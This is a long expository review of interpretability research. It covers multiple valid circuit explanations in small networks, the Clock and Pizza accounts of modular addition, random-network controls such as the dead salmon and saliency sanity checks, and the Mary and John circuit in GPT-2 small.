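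1. List every set of units and connections that links the inputs to the output.
2. Delete everything else and run what is left as a network of its own. If it gets every answer right, it is a perfect circuit.
3. Working forward from the inputs, find a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matches the activations of each unit in the circuit.

This produced 85 perfect circuits. Each could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, which makes 45,543 explanations.

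The other strategy starts with an algorithm, such as "at least one input is true, and not both". Researchers then look for units that could carry each intermediate step, test them with interchange interventions, and keep only those that score 100%. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on this network. Both passed, with 159 perfect ways to map them onto its units.

They list all 24 readings of one circuit in another XOR network of the same shape. The circuit has two units in each hidden layer. Two of the readings look like this when each gate is translated into what it implies about the original inputs:

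| Unit | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, unit A | the inputs are not both true | neither input is true |
| Layer 1, unit B | neither input is true | the inputs are not both true |
| Layer 2, unit C | the inputs are equal | both inputs are true |
| Layer 2, unit D | the inputs are not both true | exactly one input is true |
| Output | the opposite of C | a copy of D |

Both readings fit because the units aren't really binary. Unit A's activation is highest when neither input is true, intermediate when one is, and lowest when both are. To describe the unit as a logic gate, an interpreter has to choose a cut-off between "false" and "true". A cut-off of −0.003 gives "not both", and a cut-off of 0.321 gives "neither". A third person could correctly say, without using a cut-off, that A's activation falls as more inputs become true. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes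 from insisting on describing the units as logic gates.

The disagreement about C and D is harder to dismiss. In one reading the answer reaches the output through C, and in the other through D. Switching off C should ruin the answer if the first reading is right and leave it unchanged if the second is. The circuit-first strategy doesn't include this test, since it checks only that the gates fit the activations on ordinary inputs.

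Although the algorithm-first strategy does involve interventions, four of the 56 formulas tested with it fit this second network. Two of the four are "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)". When these two formulas use the same two units, which is possible, they differ only in whether a high activation counts as true or false, so they are the same explanation. But the step "at least one input is true" can be assigned to either of two units in the first layer, and renaming doesn't remove that difference. The totals probably overstate the number of distinct explanations, though there is clearly more than one.

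### Larger networks, more tasks and handwritten digits

The number of explanations grows quickly with the size of the network. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with two to five units in each hidden layer. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, the median number of explanations rose with size from 38 to 910,000 under the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the algorithm-first strategy. The circuit-first figures are underestimates because the researchers had to skip circuits that used most of the network. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first mapping.

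Training a network on several tasks at once, by contrast, reduces the number of explanations. In networks with three units per layer, trained to compute up to six logic gates in parallel, the number fell significantly up to four gates and then showed no clear change. One possible reason is that a network with little spare capacity has fewer ways of doing each task. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which do many tasks, but they also have far more units.

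Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from about 52 to 29, but those circuits had so many more readings that the total number of readings rose from about 107,000 to 285,000.

Méloux and colleagues also tried a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its 784 inputs and two layers of 128 units are too many to search, but it then narrows to three units and ends in a few tiny layers. They searched only this last part and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the first part can connect to each of these, so if the first part has one, the whole network has at least 3,209. The result shows that a more realistic task doesn't remove the problem, although the researchers designed the network to end in a part small enough to search.

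### Whether it matters

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. On the pragmatic view associated with van Fraassen, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. They point out that physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

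That comparison doesn't cover the table above, because the two readings predict different results from switching off C. Someone who wants to edit the network needs to know which reading is right.

Choosing the simplest circuit isn't enough for people who want a single explanation. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, simplicity didn't narrow the candidates to one. They also ask whether it makes sense to reject a completely different explanation because it has one extra unit. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the units it leaves out, and testing it by several criteria.

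Networks this small may be a poor guide to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, which provide very little evidence for ruling out explanations, whereas a language model can be tested on millions of sentences. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over, but they think anyone who believes it disappears at a larger scale should show why. That is a reasonable demand, but it isn't evidence that the problem persists. Later work on language models has found separate groups of neurons that can each support the same behaviour, so the concern isn't limited to small networks.

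### Narrower claims that experiments can settle

Even if the tests never single out a complete explanation, they might settle a narrower claim. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out when a limited number of interventions can establish such a claim. They prove that the average number needed is at least

log(1/α) / D*

where α is the accepted chance of asserting the claim when it is false. D* measures how well one intervention, chosen as well as possible, separates the actual mechanism from the most similar one for which the claim is false. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.1, the experimenter needs at least 30 interventions. If D* is zero, the two mechanisms give identical results and no number of experiments will help.

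He and colleagues trained 30 small networks to read a string of 0s and 1s and report whether the number of 1s so far was odd. All 30 were 100% accurate. They then swapped the activations of every possible set of hidden units to find the smallest set that carried the answer in more than 90% of swaps. This set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Anyone can repeat the swaps and get the same sizes, which could not have been learned from the networks' answers.

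The Mary and John task gave a more encouraging result. In five models built like GPT-2 small that differed only in their random starting point, exactly one pair of attention heads was enough to carry the answer. So a precise enough question about a mechanism can have a unique answer. But the result depends on the success threshold, and some of these models needed three heads when He and colleagues required 95% success. Knowing which heads carry the answer also doesn't establish what algorithm they implement.

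### A trigonometric account of clock arithmetic

Researchers studying the algorithms that small networks learn have examined modular addition more closely than almost any other task. In modular addition, the count starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number, much as a clock starts again at twelve. For example, a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers this way, going back to 0 at 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It quickly memorised those but got almost all the others wrong. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it began to get the others right too. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

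Nanda and colleagues propose that the trained network adds *a* and *b* as follows. For a frequency *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/113.

1. Turn each number into a point on a circle, (cos *wa*, sin *wa*) and (cos *wb*, sin *wb*).
2. Combine the points to get the angle of the sum:

 cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

 sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

3. Give each possible answer *c* the score cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum.
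4. Repeat this for several frequencies and add the scores.

The last step is necessary because one circle, which has a single frequency, always gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998 when the right one scores 1. This network mainly uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the number next to it about −2.

The evidence comes from the network's weights and activations as well as its answers. Nanda and colleagues broke down the network's stored representation of each number into waves and found that all but six of the 56 possible frequencies were negligible. Later parts of the network used five of those six. They then found the directions in activation space that are used to compute the output scores. The sines and cosines of *w*(*a* + *b*) explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in the activations along those directions.

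The final test was to remove parts of the network's computation. Removing any of the five frequencies made its predictions much worse, but removing everything else reduced its error by 70%. This is hard to explain if the waves are only a convenient way to describe the network. The account also helped explain grokking, since the network had begun to use the five frequencies thousands of training rounds before it got new sums right.

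### The same circle, used differently

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers to add modulo 59. Model B was an ordinary one-layer transformer. Model A was the same except that its attention was fixed to give every position equal weight. Both learned to place the numbers on circles, and both got every sum right.

The trigonometric algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, multiplies a quantity computed from *a* by one computed from *b*. Attention can do this multiplication when it varies with the input, but Model A's attention is fixed. They found that Model A uses another procedure, which they call the Pizza because it works inside the circle instead of around the edge.

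On an ordinary twelve-hour clock, each number *n* is at an angle of 30*n* degrees. To add 10 and 3, the Clock adds 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The Pizza instead takes the point halfway between 10 and 3. That point is at 15°, half the angle of the answer, and only 0.26 of the way from the centre to the edge. The network then has to double the angle. It can do so approximately with absolute values, because

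|cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t*

(At 15° the left side is 0.71 and the right side 0.87.) The resulting score for each possible answer *c* is roughly

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

Without the first factor, this would be the Clock's score. The factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are, so the Pizza is more confident about some sums than others:

| Sum | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
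|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 = 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 9 + 3 = 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, 9 and 3 are on opposite sides of the clock, so the point halfway between them is the centre. The centre is also halfway between 10 and 4, which means no procedure that starts from that point can tell 9 + 3 from 10 + 4. A Pizza network needs several circles so that sums it can't tell apart using one circle can be told apart using another.

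Model A shows this pattern. When Zhong and colleagues left it with only one circle, its accuracy fell to zero for pairs of numbers with certain gaps between them, while Model B's accuracy didn't depend on the gap. For each of Model A's main circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%.

An interpreter who knew only about the Clock could have found circles in Model A, fitted the formula, explained 75% of the variation and wrongly put the rest down to noise. Zhong and colleagues noticed the problem because they looked for a prediction on which the two accounts differ.

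Model B resembles the network that Nanda and colleagues studied and behaves like a Clock, so Zhong and colleagues' results don't show that the earlier explanation was wrong. But other networks trained on the same task don't necessarily use the same algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues trained networks with attention set at increasing levels from Model A's to Model B's, the networks changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and some apparently used a mixture.

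Many networks used neither algorithm. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and around 10% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. The others arranged them along lines or in more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks' algorithms for later study.

### Whether there are two algorithms or one

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of the same algorithm. They model it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it is 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because no other number in that list does.

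No such division is possible for a prime number like 59, so McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do something similar with approximate groups. For each unit, the numbers can be arranged around a circle so that the unit is active for a run of neighbouring numbers. Each unit narrows the answer to such a run. Units with different frequencies use different arrangements, so together they leave one answer.

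They trained networks of several designs, with one to four layers, and replaced the activations of individual units with simple waves. Accuracy stayed at 100% under many training conditions. They also predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks closely matched this prediction. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that divide it exactly.

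These results support a shared structure. But the central theorem assumes that units follow waves, and a wave is above zero along a continuous stretch, so the approximate groups are an almost immediate consequence of that assumption. Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues had already accepted that the networks use waves. Later layers of transformers also needed more complicated waves than those in the simplest version of the account.

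McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a maze in the same order but store their lists differently. As with the Mary and John sentence, whether this is one algorithm or two depends on the level of detail. But removing all but one circle harms Model A in a way that it doesn't harm Model B, so predicting what happens to a damaged network requires an account detailed enough to distinguish the Clock from the Pizza.

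*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) offers a related hypothesis, that all these networks approximate the same operation, from a torus to a circle, through different intermediate steps. A pair of numbers, each on its own circle, gives a point on a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), and modular addition turns that point into a point on a single circle. The hypothesis is plausible, but it comes close to restating the task, because any network that places its inputs on circles and adds them correctly must do something of the kind. It also doesn't settle the earlier disagreement, which is about the intermediate steps.

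For networks that use circles, the parties agree on quite a lot:

- The network represents each number by its position on one or more circles.
- Most units respond mainly to a single frequency.
- The network adds up waves of different frequencies, and the total is highest at the correct answer.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) treats the second point as established by earlier work and studies how such units combine in a network without attention. The disputes are about how the network gets from two positions to one and what to call the result.

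Some summaries leave out the dispute. In its discussion of grokking, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls trigonometric identities "the learned algorithm", a plain assertion of the kind Latour and Woolgar call type 4. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, mentions both algorithms and the attempt to unify them. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) objects to the word "the" in phrases like "the addition circuit", because it suggests one self-contained mechanism, and researchers have found several that interact. It also cites work by Feucht and colleagues suggesting that Llama 3.1 8B calculates the month six months after August with ordinary base-10 addition rather than a circle of twelve months. An algorithm found in a small network trained only on clock arithmetic may therefore be a poor guide to how a language model does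 such arithmetic.

### Networks built from a known program

In all these cases, nobody knew in advance which algorithm the network had learned. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by choosing the algorithm themselves and building a network that runs it. Tracr, a tool released by Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind in 2023, translates short programs into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can then check an interpreter's method by comparing its results with the known program.

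Conmy and colleagues used two Tracr networks to test ACDC, a program that finds circuits automatically by removing connections that make little difference. Méloux and colleagues quote the claim that ACDC "fully recovers the circuit of toy model" as a sign that researchers assume there is only one circuit to find. That assumption is more reasonable for a compiled network than for most others, because someone built the circuit into it. But finding the right connections is easier than working out what program they implement, and compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues tried to make the test more realistic by training networks to follow known programs. They had to add a penalty to stop parts outside the intended circuit from affecting the output, because a network could pass interchange interventions without using only that circuit.

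A hand-built network for XOR shows what interventions can add when the program is known. Let

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*y* = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂

and count the answer as true if *y* is above 0.5. The intended program is "*h*₁ is OR, *h*₂ is AND, and the output is OR and not AND". Someone who only watches the network run could equally well decide that the output is true when OR and AND differ. The two programs disagree only if AND is true while OR is false, which never happens with real inputs. An interchange intervention can make it happen. Run the network on 1, 1 but give *h*₁ its value for 0, 0, and *y* becomes −2. The answer is false, as the intended program predicts and the other doesn't.

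Testing a method on known algorithms can also show when it fails. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) constructed artificial scores from a pure Clock and a pure Pizza, then checked how well each algorithm's formulas fitted the other's scores. Each set of formulas explained 81% of the variation in the wrong algorithm's scores. A good fit is therefore no reason to choose one algorithm over the other, and anyone relying on that measure alone could not have noticed this in a trained network.

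A better test measures how much the fit improves when the Pizza formulas are added to the Clock formulas. The improvement was 0.19 for the artificial Pizza but at most 0.0012 for the trained networks in the study, about the same as for random noise. Zhong and colleagues' measure, which tracks how much a network's confidence depends on the gap between the two numbers, also put all the trained networks far from the Pizza. These networks almost certainly don't use the Pizza, but that doesn't prove they use the Clock, because an algorithm nobody has thought of might also pass both tests.

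## Controls with random, untrained networks

Researchers who test a method on a pure Clock know which algorithm it should find. They can also test it on a network that has learned no algorithm, by giving a trained network's architecture random weights. If the method finds an appealing explanation there too, finding the same explanation in the trained network is weak evidence that the network learned it. Sutter and colleagues' most flexible alignment maps failed this control because they matched an algorithm to untrained language models.

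### The dead salmon

The best-known control of this kind comes from neuroscience. A functional MRI scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, about 130,000 in a typical image, and records a signal related to blood flow in each one. Researchers then test whether each voxel's signal differs between conditions, such as looking at photographs and resting.

In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon while showing it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion each person felt. They counted a voxel as active if noise alone would produce such a large difference in its signal less than once in a thousand tests. By this common standard, the salmon had an 81-cubic-millimetre cluster of active voxels in its brain cavity and a smaller cluster in its spinal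 column.

At a threshold of one in a thousand, 130,000 independent tests on pure noise would produce about 130 false positives. Statistical corrections make the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. When Bennett and colleagues applied two standard corrections, no active voxels remained, even at relaxed thresholds.

Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009) reports that the researchers presented the study at a brain-mapping conference that June. Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People* explains that the fish was not thinking. The study also didn't show that brain imaging is worthless. Of the 260 relevant articles in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008, 74% had already used a correction, although only 9 of 42 researchers did so at one conference poster session.

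Correcting for the number of tests also doesn't fix other mistakes. Bennett and colleagues mention one, in which researchers select voxels because they correlate strongly with something and then report the strength of that correlation as a finding. Even a voxel that survives every correction in living people might be responding to faces rather than emotions.

### Saliency maps

Julius Adebayo and colleagues applied a similar control to image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map marks the pixels that matter most to a network's answer, often by calculating how much the answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a tiny network that computes

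f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

the map is simply the two weights, w₁ and w₂, so a network with other weights should have another map. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of trained networks, either all together, layer by layer or in one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after.

The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, gave maps that didn't depend on the network's weights or on what it had been trained to do. These methods had done well on other measures of quality. People can easily miss this failure because a map that traces the outline of a bird looks convincing, even though the outline is already in the photograph.

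*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified passed, because its maps were sensitive to the weights. For one of these methods, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the control's outcome also depends on the pictures. If a picture contains a single object, a good map and a worthless one may both highlight it. The researchers therefore made pictures containing both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the control. Its maps highlighted the object each network had learned to name and differed from the map for a random network. A failed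 control is therefore evidence against a method on the task tested, but the method may still work on another.

### Film reviews and a random BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects failures like these from across the field and adds a small new one. The researchers gave random weights to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. They averaged the activations over each sentence and looked for correlations with whether the review was positive. Some were statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations, also did better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones.

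The correlations come from the same error as the salmon result, and according to the paper, correcting for the number of tests should remove them. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because a random network's activations still encode the words in scrambled form. The probe can learn from its labelled examples that sentences containing the scrambled version of "awful" tend to be negative, so the connection with sentiment comes from the labels.

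The paper therefore proposes comparing a trained network with random networks instead of with guessing. An interpreter applies the same method to the trained network and to B random ones, then calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random networks scores as high, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty random networks are just enough to get below 0.05. The researchers used 100 in each of three experiments:

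| What the probe reads | Trained model | Layers that beat the random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | None |
| A word's part of speech | BERT | The middle layers |
| The latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia, 160 million weights | The final layers |

Every layer of the trained BERT scored well above chance on sentiment, so a study without the control would have reported success for all of them.

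In the experiment on places, the researchers randomised only part of the network. They kept its trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word before the first layer. A probe could explain about 45% of the variation in location from the embeddings alone, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The final trained layers did clearly better, so they add information about location, but much of it was already in the embeddings.

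BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and counting words like "awful" may already give a score that is hard to beat. The paper similarly notes that a layer that fails the test for parts of speech can still contain that information, but that the test gives no evidence that the network computed it.

The paper also exaggerates when it says that no "dead salmon" false positives can remain after full randomisation. With a 5% threshold, a network that has learned nothing will still pass the test up to one time in twenty, and anyone who tests twelve layers separately still needs to correct for multiple comparisons, as in the salmon study.

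### Sparse dictionaries trained on random networks

A person supplies a probe's labels, so it is unsurprising that the probe can find what that person was looking for. Sparse dictionaries are trained without labels, but they don't always reveal whether a network is trained either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on random versions of the same models. Some versions had the models' weights from before training, and others had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. In a further version, the researchers kept the trained weights but represented each word with a new list of random numbers every time it occurred, so the model couldn't tell which words it was given.

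The researchers sampled 100 features from each dictionary. The language model Llama 3.1 70B read passages in which a feature was active and wrote an explanation of it. Given passages with certain words marked, it then used the explanation to judge which markings were correct. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random networks, while those for the version without stable words were near chance. Random networks did worse in the smallest models. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that scores of this kind clearly separated trained from random networks with only one layer.

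These are some of the features that Heap and colleagues printed for the largest model, with Llama's explanations shortened:

| Network | What activates the feature most | Llama's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | "Development", in "Economic Development" | Economic concepts, development and business |
| Random | "Fest", in "Comic Fest" | Parts of proper nouns, surnames or foreign words |
| Random | "Stark", in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark" | People or entities with authority over something |
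| Random | "Christian", in "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders" | Proper nouns and other words, often about religion or technology |

All the weights in the untrained networks were random, including the embeddings, so nothing in them could connect "Stark" with authority. The feature does respond to "Stark", but Llama made up the claim about authority.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, turned the control around. They left the network trained and fixed part of the dictionary at random values. On Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight model from Google, these partly random dictionaries did nearly as well as ordinary ones:

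| Measure | Ordinary dictionary | Partly random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Ease of interpretation | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's answers through features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row weakens the argument that a feature must be real because changing it has a useful effect. But one version of the control let training move each direction partway from its random starting point. Korznikov and colleagues set a limit that allowed training to determine up to 36% of a direction's squared length, so some of the success may be due to learning.

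They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Three of the four types of dictionary they tried explained about 71% of the variation in these activations but found only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth type found 43%, and in a simpler test where all the features were equally common, it found 99.9%. So dictionaries can recover real features, but explaining most of the variation doesn't show that they have.

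### Structure that survives random weights

One reply to these results is that the dictionaries may be right about the random networks. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a long list with only a few nonzero entries, such as which words are present, and D gives each entry a direction. Multiplying by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

Although the directions have changed, z is the same list, so a dictionary might still find its entries. Heap and colleagues suggest that dictionaries might faithfully describe the simple things a random network does, such as preserving the structure of its input. They also found that a small random network made even featureless noise easier to describe with few active entries, so some of the apparent structure may come from the architecture. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

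If this reply is correct, "Stark" is a real feature of the random network, but it isn't evidence that the network has learned anything.

Another reply is that better measures can tell the networks apart. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation is spread over different words:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on word i. A feature that responds only to "Stark" has an H of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an H of 3. The average H rose from layer to layer in the trained networks, while in the random networks it tended to be low and did not rise. Some features in the trained networks responded to many different words and were still easy to explain, whereas in the random networks, features that responded to more words were usually harder to explain. A high H alone is not enough, since the version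 without stable words also scored high.

Trained and random networks also differ in whether the same dictionary features recur when the dictionary is retrained from another random starting point. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features from a random GPT-2 can also get high interpretation scores, but they don't recur.

Some methods largely pass the control. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features directly in a model's activations, without training a dictionary. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the method averaged 0.801 for a trained Qwen model and 0.608 for a random one, 0.763 and 0.603 for Gemma, and 0.844 and 0.679 for Mistral. None of 175 features reached the threshold of 0.75 in the random Qwen and Gemma models, but 11 did in the random Mistral model. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between input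 embeddings. It used only one random network per model, so the formula for p could not give a value below 0.5, but the gaps between the trained and random scores are large.

### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that researchers often lump together as unreliability.

Estimation error comes from having too little data or mishandling it. Examples include the salmon's active voxels and features that appear in one training run of a dictionary but not in the next.

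Misspecification means that even the best explanation under consideration fits badly. An example is considering only the Clock as an explanation of Zhong and colleagues' Model A, where more data would not improve the fit.

Méloux and colleagues found non-identifiability in their small networks. The paper's example is a toy network that copies its input X to two units, A and B, and answers 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit containing only A, only B, or both always gives the right answer. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates. An experimenter can rule out the circuit containing only B by setting A to 1 when X is 0, because the network then answers 1 while that circuit predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the circuit containing only A, which leaves the circuit containing both.

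The last problem is that a probe may not measure what the researcher claims. The probe on random BERT measures whether somebody could work out a review's sentiment from the activations, which is different from whether BERT "represents sentiment".

Correcting for the number of tests partly addresses the first problem, and random networks expose many cases of the last. But a random-network control can't resolve non-identifiability. Méloux and colleagues' trained XOR networks compute a function that most random networks don't, and they still have thousands of explanations.

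To make these problems easier to spot, the paper suggests treating an explanation as a statistical model that a researcher fits to a network, much as an economist fits a line to data. The researcher has to choose which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations to consider and how to measure errors. The score of an explanation e is then its average error,

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

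where D measures how far apart two answers are. Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case: if the questions are swaps and D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, the accuracy is 1 − L(e). Adding questions can never increase the number of explanations with no errors, and in the toy network it reduces them from three to one.

Like Williams and colleagues, the paper holds that no explanation of a network is the single correct one. But once a researcher has fixed the questions, the candidate explanations and the measure of error, which candidate scores best depends on the network and not on anyone's preferences. Realists, who believe that a network runs one true algorithm, can use the same framework because they also need evidence that singles out that algorithm. A researcher could still choose questions that favour a particular explanation. The paper asks only that researchers report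 their choices, which at least lets a sceptic repeat the analysis with different questions.

### What a trained network can still be called

When a finding passes the control, the input words, the architecture and the interpreter's method probably can't produce it on their own, so the trained weights contribute something. In the experiment on places, training made locations easier to read from Pythia's final layers than they would be if those layers were random. This conclusion doesn't depend on who trained the model or what they say about it.

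The control doesn't establish that Pythia uses this information when it writes, which would take an intervention. It also doesn't determine how the information should be described. The paper lists the experiment under "World Models", a term that suggests something like an internal map. Someone else could say that the final layers record which place names tend to occur in the same texts, as the names of nearby places often do. The probe's score and the value of p are the same under both descriptions.

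Comparing the model with more random networks would not show whether it has learned a map or only which names occur together, since random networks have learned neither. The experiment using pictures with a digit and a shape is closer to the control needed to justify a label, because the researchers compared networks that had learned different things. A similar control for Pythia would require training one model on text from which it could learn a map and another on text from which it could learn only which names occur together, then finding a test that distinguishes the two models.

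## Interventions on open language models, repeated by others

Random-network controls can show that a result depends on training, but not whether it would hold up if someone else tried another kind of intervention or another model. Anyone can test this by downloading the weights of GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Later work on these models has mostly confirmed that the components researchers identified affect the output, but has cast more doubt on claims about what those components represent.

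### The whole Mary and John circuit

Wang and colleagues included 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads in their circuit for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found the heads by working backwards from the answer with path patching, which replaces what a head sends to one chosen destination and leaves its other connections to attention heads alone:

1. Replace what a head sends directly to the output with what it sends for a sentence with three unrelated names. Note which heads reduce Mary's lead over John the most.
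2. Replace what earlier heads send to those heads, and again note which replacements reduce the lead.
3. Continue back towards the input.

The heads fell into seven groups:

| Group | Role in the sentence, according to Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before it |
| Duplicate token heads | Look back from the second "John" to the first and pass on its place |
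| Induction heads | Look back from the second "John" to the word after the first, and pass on the same place |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name mover heads | Promote "Mary" if someone switches off the name movers |

The evidence for these roles varies in quality. To test whether the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This evidence is strong because it comes from the head's weights as well as its behaviour in the sentence. They had only partial evidence for the duplicate token heads. These heads attend to earlier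 copies of a word, even in random text, but Wang and colleagues ran out of time to check whether their weights compare words and copy positions.

In earlier research, "induction head" meant a head that continues a repeated sequence. In this circuit, these heads seem to supply a position instead, so a reader who relied on the name would misunderstand their role. Wang and colleagues didn't investigate how the heads supply it.

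They also tested the circuit as a whole. If F is the average lead of the right name over the wrong one, M the full model and C the circuit with everything outside it ablated, then

|F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46, compared with F(M) = 3.56

so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's lead. But a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer, with a gap of only 0.1. Leaving out the heads that lower Mary's score probably helped it. A circuit can therefore match the model's performance better by leaving out components that the model uses.

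A harder test removes the same heads, K, from both the circuit and the model:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If the circuit includes everything relevant, this gap should stay small whichever set of heads K is. It did when Wang and colleagues chose K at random or removed a whole group. But when they searched for the K that made it largest, they found sets that gave a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original lead. These sets usually mixed heads from several groups, and nobody had an explanation for them.

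The circuit also leaves out the model's MLP layers, which sit between the attention layers and process each position in the text separately. GPT-2 small can still do the task without any single MLP layer other than the first, but it fails when all the later ones are removed together. The listed heads are therefore only part of the mechanism, which also needs components no one had described.

### Heads that take over

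Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. They ablated all the name movers to make sure they hadn't missed any, and the model's score for "Mary" relative to the other name barely fell. Path patching on the ablated model then revealed other heads that had started to affect the output directly.

The researchers selected the eight heads with the largest effect. Before the ablation, four of them behaved much like ordinary name movers, but two attended equally to both names, one paid more attention to the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subject of the clause, which is also John. The measurements support only the claim that these heads contribute more to Mary's lead when the name movers are off. At least some of them do something else the rest of the time, so the label "backup" does not fully describe them.

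Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 might compensate for ablated parts because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But in 2023 McGrath and colleagues found that later layers also compensate for ablated ones in language models trained without dropout, which they called the Hydra effect. Dropout may still contribute in GPT-2, but it can't be the general explanation.

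Because of self-repair, a small effect from ablation doesn't show that a component did little, so researchers also have to measure its direct effect.

### What later work kept and changed

Later work supports the findings about the late heads most strongly. *VISIT* and the 2024 study with sparse dictionaries found these heads with methods that don't rely on path patching. He and colleagues' five retrained models also rely on a few heads for this task, so this isn't peculiar to OpenAI's copy of the network. Model size may matter more than retraining. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, a larger model, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads that directly affect the output, but some of them don't attend to the two names.

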